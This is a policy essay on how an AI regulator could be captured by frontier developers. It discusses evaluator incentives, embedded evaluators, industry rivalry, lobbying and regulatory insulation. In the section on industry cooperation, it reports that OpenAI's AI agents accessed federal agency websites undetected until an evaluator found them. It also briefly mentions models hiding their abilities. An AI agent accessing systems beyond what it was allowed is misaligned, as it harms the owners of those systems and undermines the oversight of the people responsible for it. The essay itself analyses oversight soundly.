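Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could take its business to another, so an agency that was too strict risked losing customers. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Rules against paying for a particular result would not have removed this pressure, because a strict agency could still have lost future work.

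The small number of frontier developers would make the pressure worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier earns $80 million a year, $20 million from each of four developers. A harsh report on one developer raises the chance of losing its business by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $6 million a year. An overly lenient report could cost the verifier its licence and all $80 million. The verifier therefore expects to lose more from leniency only if it carries more than a 7.5% chance of losing the licence. If the same income came equally from 40 clients, the expected loss from a harsh report would be only $600,000, and the threshold would fall to 0.75%.

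The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one. If officials rechecked one report in five and caught half of the overly lenient reports they rechecked, a lenient verifier would face a 10% chance of losing its licence, which would be enough to deter it in the four-client example.

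That deterrent works only if officials are willing to revoke a licence. If only three verifiers had the staff to assess a frontier developer, revoking one licence might leave the other two unable to handle the work. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small organisations might refuse the work without this protection, but it gives verifiers less reason to be careful.

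A better arrangement would have the Under Secretary choose each developer's verifier and pay it from a mandatory fee on all large developers. A developer then couldn't replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The verifier would have to please the Under Secretary instead, so this would help only if the Under Secretary wanted strict reports.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

Some private evaluators already work inside developers, though no law requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared the six to the resident examiners at banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

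In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR has more freedom to publish under these agreements than the FRONTIER Act would give a verifier, but it has no legal right to stay on as an evaluator. Redactions are also hard for outsiders to judge, because a blacked-out paragraph might hide instructions for an attack or evidence that the company had ignored a warning. The FRONTIER Act would require the public version of a report to describe and justify what was missing. METR and the other evaluators could ask for the same condition, and for a rule that no delay in publication could last beyond the model's release.

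An evaluator also needs developers' employees who will talk to it. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

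The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the researchers' messages and the policies that applied to them. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later shows that it was still willing to give the organisation access. This fits OpenAI's claim that it objected to how the researchers handled information, though it may also have made the agreement to answer the criticism. Either way, employees who aren't sure what the rules allow now have a reason to tell METR less.

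The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a developer's staff and let members of the public report serious incidents confidentially. But it doesn't bar a developer from firing someone for what she tells a verifier. Congress could add that protection and require verifiers to keep legitimate trade secrets confidential, so that employees wouldn't have to guess which facts they could safely share.

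## Whether rivalry among AI developers limits capture

In June 2026 Amazon, which also develops AI, complained to the Treasury about a possible danger from Anthropic's models. Developers compete for customers, staff and investors, so an AGI authority might learn a lot from each of them about the others. But they also share some interests, and on those the authority might hear much the same thing from all of them.

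### How rivals can inform a regulator

In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled a decision-maker who has to rely on people with a stake in the outcome. These people know the truth and can withhold evidence but can't fake it. If the decision-maker is about to make a mistake, anyone who would gain from the right decision will produce the evidence for it. The decision-maker doesn't have to be an expert or know what to ask, as long as every possible mistake would hurt at least one of these people.

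This could help McCarty's official, who accepted a testing period two weeks too short because only the developer knew the right length. A competitor that had already run the longer tests would have a reason to show her the results.

A regulator can also compare firms. If a developer says a safeguard would take a year to build, officials can ask why a rival built it in a month. This doesn't work if no developer has built the safeguard.

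Gary Becker's 1983 theory of pressure groups gives another reason for optimism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule to keep out small developers would earn the large ones $100 million. The small developers would have about as much reason to lobby as the large ones if the rule cost them $110 million, and much more if it cost them $300 million. Becker therefore expected competition between groups to work against the most wasteful policies. But this depends on the losers being able to organise. A rival developer can hire lobbyists, whereas the people whom an unsafe model might harm are scattered and mostly don't know that they would be the ones harmed.

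### A fault in one model and a fault in both

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell competing models, and a regulator takes any model with a proven fault off the market for three months. The withdrawn model's developer loses $200 million in sales over that time. If its rival's model is still available, the developer loses another $100 million to the rival because some customers switch.

| What the regulator learns | Effect on A | Effect on B | Who would report it |
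|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's model has the fault | Loses $300 million | Gains $100 million | B |
| Both models have the fault | Loses $200 million | Loses $200 million | Neither |

If developer A's model has a fault that developer B's model lacks, B will show the regulator the evidence. If both models have the fault, perhaps because both developers use the same training method, neither developer will report it, and the regulator can't tell from their silence whether the models are safe.

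B might try to report A's fault and hide its own. B would gain from this only if it thought there was less than a one in three chance that the regulator would then check B's model. A regulator that always checked every model after a complaint would therefore catch more shared faults per complaint, but it would receive fewer complaints.

The example also assumes that B can find A's faults. B can test a model that A sells to the public, but not one that A uses only internally. A regulator worried about internal models would get little help from rivals, except through staff who had changed employers.

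### What competitors have in common

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones, and this applies to frontier developers. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $20 million and would save an industry $100 million. If the industry had four equal firms, each would save $25 million and so would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. If it had 100, each would save only $1 million and would rather let the others pay.

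Frontier developers have several reasons to cooperate. All of them would probably prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones, and would want limits on lawsuits by people their models harm. Established firms also gain if newcomers find it hard to enter the market.

The developers also recruit from the same pool of experts. An official who offends one developer can still hope for a job at another, but not if she has proposed a rule that all of them dislike.

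American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but it doesn't stop them from lobbying together. The Supreme Court settled this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned jointly against truckers.

Rivalry could also make it more likely that one developer captures the regulator and uses it against the others. The regulator might write a standard around that developer's methods, or hire mostly from its staff. The other developers would have the money and knowledge to expose this, so it should be easier to notice than favouritism towards the whole industry. But they could expose it only if they could see the regulator's decisions and reasons, which they could not when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June.

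### The Massachusetts evaluation bill

AI developers' clearest split of 2026 was over a Massachusetts bill. In July the state Senate voted to require independent reviews of the catastrophic risks of leading models at least once every 120 days. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the evaluators would judge a model's dangers themselves instead of checking whether its developer had followed its own guidelines. The state would publish the findings but couldn't use them to halt development.

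Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI said the proposal's reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers lawmakers feared. It preferred a law like Illinois's, which requires a yearly audit. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared that audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart. Google also disagreed with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

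This is roughly what Milgrom and Roberts would predict. OpenAI pointed out a burden that Anthropic had little reason to emphasise, and Anthropic's support made it harder to claim that no developer could tolerate such frequent reviews. Legislators heard a better debate than a united industry would have given them, though both companies were describing burdens that outsiders couldn't easily check.

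The split hasn't yet produced a law. The reviews are part of an economic development bill, and the state House passed its own version without them. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The delay may not be about AI, because the bill covers many other subjects.

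The provision's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, spoke in October at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop. Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, reports his view that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards. The logo doesn't show that Anthropic shaped the bill, but a legislator who faces opposition from most of an industry may come to rely on the one company that agrees with him, which would give it unusual influence over the details.

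### Rival election spending

AI companies and their investors also paid for opposing campaigns in the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

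| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

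Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First but barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it on one race, the Democratic primary in a Manhattan district. Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, lost that race to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. So the network that wanted light regulation defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation elected.

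Neither network did well in November. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, its most in any competitive race, and lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results suggest that the industry couldn't buy the Congress it wanted, but rivalry may not have been the main reason. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, so many of the same candidates could have lost because of public hostility even if the industry had been united.

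Money can also influence politicians without changing who wins. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it could hope for gratitude from candidates who were almost certain to win. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might hesitate to write an AI law, even though a rival group spent more to defend Bores.

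### A national regulator and the White House commitment

Developers have also disagreed about whether the country needs a national AI regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

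The disagreement was real but narrow. The chief executives who praised the plan were endorsing a body that the industry would pay for and help to run, and Zuckerberg apparently thought even a national regulator of that sort went too far. We can't tell from this whether any of them would have supported a publicly funded authority with no industry seats on its board. Zuckerberg also made his case in private. Rivals can't correct a claim they haven't heard, so a president who takes such calls one at a time loses much of the benefit of hearing from both sides.

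On 29 September, executives from both camps signed the same commitment. About 20 executives and investors came to a White House lunch, including Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Nadella, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. The commitment, which Trump also signed, was only "morally binding". It recommended controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions by AI systems, and an outside auditor who would report to an independent committee. Zuckerberg explained that this committee was each company's own board. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), no public authority would receive the reports or be able to impose sanctions.

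Görgen, a critic of the pact, considers it the moment when self-regulation became state policy. The pact shows that companies with sharply different public positions could all accept a system in which they mostly checked themselves. It is weaker evidence that they all preferred such a system, because the president wanted the pact and a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic in June had good reason to sign. The day before the lunch, Amodei had given the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, so he evidently hadn't accepted the pact as a substitute for law.

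Private talks between the companies are better evidence of a common interest, because the companies started them. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would help decide how developers report incidents. Altman told his staff that the companies would have to create it without the government.

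The way some incidents came to light also suggests that an authority shouldn't count on rivals to find each other's incidents. In September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC earlier in the year. The evaluator Transluce discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. A competitor would have had trouble finding them because it couldn't see what OpenAI's agents were doing.

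### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). A developer that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others, so developers have a reason to slow down together. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

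Amodei wrote that, for antitrust reasons, the government should mediate or at least enable the companies' discussions. Companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel.

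Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court would have to decide whether the executives had made an agreement or had only supported the same idea in public.

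Specialists mostly oppose an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about the question, and most of those it quoted thought existing law was enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Many wanted guidance from the government, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. The panel isn't a representative sample, and the Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the people it quoted.

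*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Some politicians are more sympathetic, including Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts congressman who is open to an exemption (Bedford and Lopez, 2026, *An antitrust exemption for major AI companies?*).

An exemption could weaken an AGI authority even if the companies were sincere. Once developers had agreed on a pace and on the evidence for it, they would have less reason to challenge one another's claims in front of the authority. The authority could avoid this by hearing from each developer separately and then setting the pace itself. If the companies needed to meet, officials could attend and publish a record, and the law could forbid discussion of prices or customers.

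### Whether safety rules protect established developers

Critics on both the right and the left suspect that developers want safety rules for commercial reasons. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. He notes that Amodei's September essay proposed audits but didn't mention liability for harm. Liability would grow with a company's sales and so would cost Anthropic more. He thinks Meta has the most to lose from strict federal approval, because it gives away its models, which are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

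The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a law that lets drug companies design the approval process for cheap copies of their own medicines. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their business. In The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

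Karpf adds that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A general slowdown would tend to preserve its lead. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named as suitable, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are worth disclosing, but they don't show that METR has been lenient with Anthropic. OpenAI has since given METR access too.

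Amodei replies that Anthropic has always studied AI's dangers and supported well-considered regulation, even when this brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture. In June he also wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models, which could include Anthropic's own. This proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

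Fixed costs do burden small developers more than large ones. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Legislators can fix this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act exempts them from its strictest rules, so a typical start-up wouldn't have to pay for a verifier.

An exemption based on size helps open models less. A developer can withdraw a closed model if an evaluator finds a serious fault, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A rule requiring models to be recallable would therefore hurt Meta more than Anthropic, even though both are large companies. The difficulty of recalling a faulty model might also justify the rule, and under Carpenter and Moss's test it would be capture only if it harmed the public.

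Anthropic's critics accuse it of different things. Erickson fears that it wants rules strict enough to shut out competitors, whereas Hashim thinks its October draft bill would arguably make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is today. Both could be right, since a company might want demanding audits for everyone and little government power over its own releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei listed principles for legislation alongside steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. That could be a sign of good faith, but it also means that a law based on those principles would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that hadn't taken those steps.

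A developer's motives matter less if legislators judge each rule by who would pay for it and what danger it would reduce. They could ask every developer that supports a rule to estimate the cost to itself and to its competitors, then show the competitors those estimates. Milgrom and Roberts's argument should apply well here, because a company that would suffer from an unfair rule has a strong incentive to object.

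### Where developers divide and where they unite

The record of 2026 fits the two-developer example fairly well. Companies argued openly when a rule or a fault would affect them differently, and did so much less when it would affect them all the same way.

| Issue | What developers did |
|---|---|
| Possible faults in one company's models | Amazon complained about Anthropic |
| Outside evaluations every four months | Anthropic was in favour, OpenAI and Google against |
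| A national regulator | Zuckerberg objected, while other chief executives praised an industry-funded body |
| One national law instead of state laws | Anthropic's draft and Leading the Future both wanted one, but disagreed about how strict it should be |
| Reports that go only to company boards | Executives from both camps signed the White House commitment |
| Coordinated slowing | Amodei, Altman and Musk all responded favourably |
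| Liability for harm | No prominent split |

The last row is the least certain. Developers may disagree about liability in private, and the fact that Amodei doesn't mention it in one essay is weak evidence of what the others want.

An AGI authority could use this pattern to decide where to assign its few experts. Rivals will look for faults in each other's released models at their own expense, so the authority's staff could concentrate on faults that several developers might share and on models that no competitor can see. The staff would still have to repeat any test that a rival submitted. In June the government restricted Anthropic's models after Amazon complained, but by Anthropic's account government testers later judged the models' safeguards to be very strong.

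The authority could also reward developers for reporting faults they share with rivals, much as antitrust agencies spare the first cartel member that confesses. In the two-developer example, suppose that the first company to report a shared fault had its model off the market for half a month instead of three months. It would lose about $33 million in sales while both models were unavailable, then gain about $83 million from its rival's customers. Reporting would leave it about $50 million ahead, and each company would have to worry that the other might report first. The authority would have to be sure that half a month was long enough to repair the fault, or offer a different reward, such as a lower fine.

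There may be shared dangers that no developer has noticed or wants to investigate. The authority would need evidence about these from people who lose when every developer is wrong. For example, an insurer that covers hospitals against cyberattacks would want to know about a weakness in all the leading models and would have no model of its own to protect.

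## Whether insulation from elected officials makes capture more or less likely

A developer doesn't need to persuade an AGI authority's staff if it can persuade the politicians above them. Amazon, for example, took its complaint about Anthropic's models to a cabinet member. Insulation would partly block that route, but it would also leave fewer people outside the industry with the power to correct the authority's mistakes. Which effect would be larger depends on who would influence the authority in the politicians' place.

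### The case for insulation

Elected officials need money and votes, and companies can lawfully help them get both, for example by funding a super PAC that supports a senator's campaign. Companies can't help a regulator's examiners in this way, because examiners don't run for office.

Rachel Barkow writes in the Texas Law Review that donations and lobbying give an industry influence with the legislators who oversee its regulator, and that those legislators can cut the regulator's budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats of budget cuts if the agency pursued aggressive rules, including one when he tried to make auditors more independent of their clients.

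Industry can put pressure on presidents too. Barkow cites an account by the legal scholar Thomas McGarity in which White House operatives promised to intervene in a workplace safety rule if the textile industry made a large contribution to the president's re-election committee. An agency head whom the president couldn't dismiss would have had less to fear from resisting such an intervention.

Elections also make politicians impatient. If an AGI authority delayed a model for three months, the developer, its investors and its customers would notice at once, but nobody could point to an accident the delay had prevented. A politician facing election the following year might gain more by ending the delay than by defending it. An official with a seven-year term could more easily wait for better evidence.

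### The case against insulation

The opposing argument is that if the president had less control over an agency, groups that answer to fewer people would have more. In *Presidential Administration*, Elena Kagan (2001) identifies these groups as the agency's own officials, interest groups and congressional committees. A president, by contrast, needs support from the whole country and takes the blame when government fails.

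Committees are a particular concern because legislators tend to join the ones that matter most to their districts. Members from farming areas, for example, join agriculture committees and get to know organised farm interests. A committee on AI might attract members whose districts contain developers' offices or data centres.

Kagan cites research indicating that Congress is better able to dictate to the commissioners of independent agencies than to cabinet secretaries. She explains this by the president's veto. A president who has publicly backed an agency's decision will probably defend it against Congress, but one who had nothing to do with the decision has less reason to. Insulating an agency from the president may therefore leave it more exposed to the legislators whom industry lobbies. Levitt's experience fits both Kagan's account and Barkow's, because the SEC was already an independent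 agency when legislators threatened its budget.

An insulated agency may also end up dealing mainly with the industry it regulates. Bernstein warned that independence from the president can leave an agency without political allies. If ministers had no say over an AGI authority, journalists and voters might also pay less attention to it, but developers would still contact it about every new model. Kagan adds that agencies left to themselves tend to become slow and set in their ways, which would be a serious fault in a regulator of a technology that changes every few months.

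Insulation can also protect an agency that the industry has already captured. In *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, Bagley (2010) argues that Congress and the president can fix such an agency only if they have good information about the problem and the will to act. Strong legal protections would make that harder, because politicians would first have to change the law. Barkow cites research by the political scientist David Lewis, who found that agencies insulated from presidential control last longer than others, but this durability is an advantage only while the agency works well.

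Kagan acknowledges a weakness in the argument for presidential control. Few people choose a president because of a single regulatory decision, so a president can usually favour a small group on one issue without losing many votes. AI might be an exception if the public stays worried about it, though a voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about how the government should test models.

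Kagan's argument also depends on openness. She thinks presidents respond most to the general public when their control of an agency is visible, and she criticises the Reagan administration for keeping its interventions confidential. By that standard, the White House's reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its results is a poor example of democratic control, because voters can't hold a president responsible for decisions they don't know about.

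### Whether White House review corrects capture or carries it

American presidents already review many agencies' rules, which provides some evidence of how political control works. Since the Reagan administration, agencies have had to show the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, that their major rules are worth the cost. As of 2010, according to Barkow, presidents exempted most independent agencies from this review. The Government Accountability Office found that OIRA's review led to significant changes in eight of 12 rules in one study and 24 of 85 in an earlier one.

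Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg defended White House review of agency rules in 1986 by arguing that regulation tends to favour narrow, well-organised groups at the public's expense. A central office might correct that bias. Because it deals with many industries, it should also be harder for any one of them to win over than a specialist agency.

In *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, Bagley and Revesz (2006) find it implausible that industry would routinely capture agencies but never the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews their rules, because the same companies can lobby both and OIRA works less openly. They also object that the budget office has clung to its original mission of reducing costs. OIRA mostly examines rules that agencies propose and rarely asks about rules they have failed to propose.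 Between 2001 and 2006, it sent only 14 letters urging agencies to act.

Review that corrects mistakes in only one direction can favour industry even if the reviewers are honest. Suppose the right testing period for every AI model is six weeks, but an AGI authority mistakenly sets four weeks for half the models and eight for the others. If the White House shortens the eight-week periods to six but never looks at the four-week ones, each correction is right, but the average falls from six weeks to five, so the public gets too little testing overall.

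Steinzor (2012) considers OIRA a central reason for the failure of American health and safety regulation, and cites the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and a mining disaster in West Virginia as signs of that failure. Blaming OIRA for either disaster would require showing that it weakened or blocked a rule that could have prevented that disaster. The agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the spill was part of a cabinet department, and its lack of formal independence did not make it a vigilant regulator.

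Livermore and Revesz, in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, propose making the review less one-sided by having OIRA examine petitions for new rules that agencies had rejected or left unanswered. Agencies would still set their own priorities, but someone outside would notice when they failed to act. For example, a university laboratory might ask an AGI authority to test whether models can hide their abilities. If the authority ignored the request for six months, the White House could demand an explanation.

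This would help only if petitioners knew enough to ask for the right tests and the president wanted to hear from them. Barkow doubts that groups with little money or organisation will often take part in White House review. She also thinks a president who favours deregulation is unlikely to use the review to demand more rules. The petition scheme would therefore work best under presidents already inclined to supervise the industry.

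### What comparisons of regulators have found

Several studies compare regulators that had different relationships with politicians, but none of them measures capture alone.

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, compared American states where voters elect utility regulators with states where politicians appoint them. They argued that when regulators are appointed, electricity policy becomes one of many issues on which voters judge a governor. Most voters care more about schools or taxes, so the governor can favor the utilities without losing many votes. An elected regulator has to defend her record on electricity alone. Their data on prices over time supported this argument, with prices more favorable to consumers in states that elected their regulators.

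Both sides can use that finding. It suggests that industry can exert influence through politicians with many responsibilities, as supporters of insulation fear. But the better-performing regulators answered directly to voters, so they were hardly insulated from public opinion. Low electricity prices are also an imperfect sign of independence, since an elected regulator might hold prices down so far that utilities neglect their equipment. And if the head of an AGI authority were elected, developers could pay for the campaigns.

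The evidence from Europe is more favourable to insulation. In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, Edwards and Waverman (2006) studied the fees that new telephone companies had to pay to connect to the established company's network in 15 European Union countries from 1997 to 2003. Fees were higher where the government owned more of the established company, which suggests that governments protected their own investments. This effect was weaker where the telephone regulator had more legal independence.

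The finding applies most directly to governments with a financial stake in a firm. A government that owned shares in a frontier developer, or relied on one for military systems, might have a similar reason to protect it. High connection fees can also result from legitimate costs, such as those of running a network in a mountainous country.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), a study of American banks by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, has the cleanest design because it compares different supervisors at the same banks. Federal and state supervisors took turns examining certain banks on a schedule fixed by law, so neither the banks nor the supervisors could choose who came next. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors' leniency was associated with costly outcomes, including more bank failures.

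State supervisors seem to have been more lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. Agarwal and his co-authors found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at banks. Greater distance from local concerns may therefore have made federal supervisors stricter, but the study didn't isolate the effect of legal protection from politicians. An AGI authority inside a ministry responsible for economic growth might be similarly lenient, even if its staff weren't hoping for jobs in the industry.

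The federal pay study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues is less encouraging about insulation, since it linked agencies' autonomy with what the researchers interpreted as leniency. But such comparisons are hard to interpret, because Congress doesn't insulate agencies at random. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, whom Barkow cites, found that Congress created independent agencies more often when the president belonged to the opposing party. Legislators may also insulate an agency because they expect its industry to put strong pressure on it. Insulated agencies could then show more signs of capture than others even if insulation reduced capture, much as hospital patients are sicker than other people even though treatment helps them.

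Legal independence can also be a poor guide to how independent an agency is in practice. According to Barkow, a study of the Federal Communications Commission, an independent agency, found that party membership accounted for roughly 75% of its divided decisions. Another study found that the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust decisions changed with the membership of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw it. Comparing agencies by their legal protections may therefore miss much of the political influence on them.

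### An illustration of when insulation helps

A little arithmetic can show what the two sides disagree about. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

Let *i* be the degree of insulation, from 0 if politicians fully control the authority to 1 if they have no influence over it. Let *p* be how far politicians lean towards the industry, and *d* how far the authority's professional surroundings do, meaning its staff, advisers and regular contacts. A lean of 0 is neutral, and a lean of 100 means giving developers whatever they want. The authority's total lean is then:

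(1 − *i*)*p* + *id*

Insulation replaces some of the politicians' lean, *p*, with the lean of the professional surroundings, *d*, so it helps only if *d* is below *p*. In this example, *p* is 40.

| Main source of staff | Lean of surroundings (*d*) | Total lean with weak insulation (*i* = 0.2) | Total lean with strong insulation (*i* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and other agencies | 20 | 36 | 24 |
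| Frontier developers | 60 | 44 | 56 |

The same legal protection reduces the lean by 12 points in one case and increases it by 12 in the other. An AGI authority would therefore need to know where its staff will come from before deciding how insulated to be.

Suppose that recruits from developers have an average lean toward the industry of 70, other recruits have an average lean of 10, and nothing else affects the regulator's lean, *d*. If half the staff came from developers, *d* would be 40, the same as the politicians' lean, *p*, and insulation would make no difference. Insulation would make capture less likely if the share were smaller and more likely if it were larger. If politicians had a lean of 55, the threshold would rise to three-quarters. The real figures are unknown, and people who left a developer in protest might lean against the industry.

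The example so far assumes that insulation doesn't change the authority's surroundings, but Bernstein's argument implies that an isolated agency spends more of its time with industry. Suppose *d* rises from 20 with no insulation to 40 with full insulation, so that *d* = 20 + 20*i*. With *p* still at 40, the total lean becomes 40 − 20*i* + 20*i*². It falls to a minimum of 35 at *i* = 0.5 and returns to 40 at full insulation. On these numbers, partial insulation would be better than either extreme.

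The formula also treats the industry as a single interest, which leaves out one of the main dangers of political control. Suppose politicians lean 60 towards one developer and 60 against its rival. Their average lean is zero, so no problem would show up in the formula, yet they would distort decisions about both companies. The reported removal of CAISI's director over his past work for Anthropic raised concerns about this kind of favoritism. Because of this danger, insulation could be worth having even if *d* were somewhat higher than *p*.

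Insulation can also reduce harm by keeping policy steady when governments change. Suppose that politicians' lean towards developers alternates between 10 and 70, and that harm grows with the square of the lean because large mistakes do disproportionate damage. The average lean is 40, but the average harm is 2,500 units, the same as from a constant lean of 50. An insulated authority with a constant lean of 45 would cause 2,025 units of harm, even though it leans further towards developers on average.

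In reality *p* and *d* are also connected, because politicians usually choose the people who run an insulated agency. Barkow reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of 20 months to get a majority from their own party on independent commissions. After that, a commission tends to follow the president's priorities, so fixed terms may only delay political influence.

### Protections besides job security

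Barkow considers protection from dismissal useful but not enough. Presidents seldom need to dismiss their appointees, because they choose them for loyalty. Many appointees also leave voluntarily after about two years. She therefore pays more attention to protections that lawyers have tended to overlook, including an agency's funding, its hiring rules and its power to publish information.

An agency may be free to request money but have little control over how much it gets. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, but it still went decades without a significant increase after inflation. Fees from the regulated industry can remove this budget pressure, as long as companies can't choose their regulator. Some federal bank regulators competed for fee-paying lenders partly by overriding state consumer protection laws.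 An AGI authority could avoid this by charging every frontier developer a compulsory fee set by a formula in the law.

The law can also limit who runs the agency. Barkow suggests requiring professional qualifications for its leaders and restricting their later jobs. In the illustration, secure funding increases *i*, and staffing rules can lower *d*. An authority with secure funding that still hired mostly from developers could therefore be worse off than one that politicians controlled.

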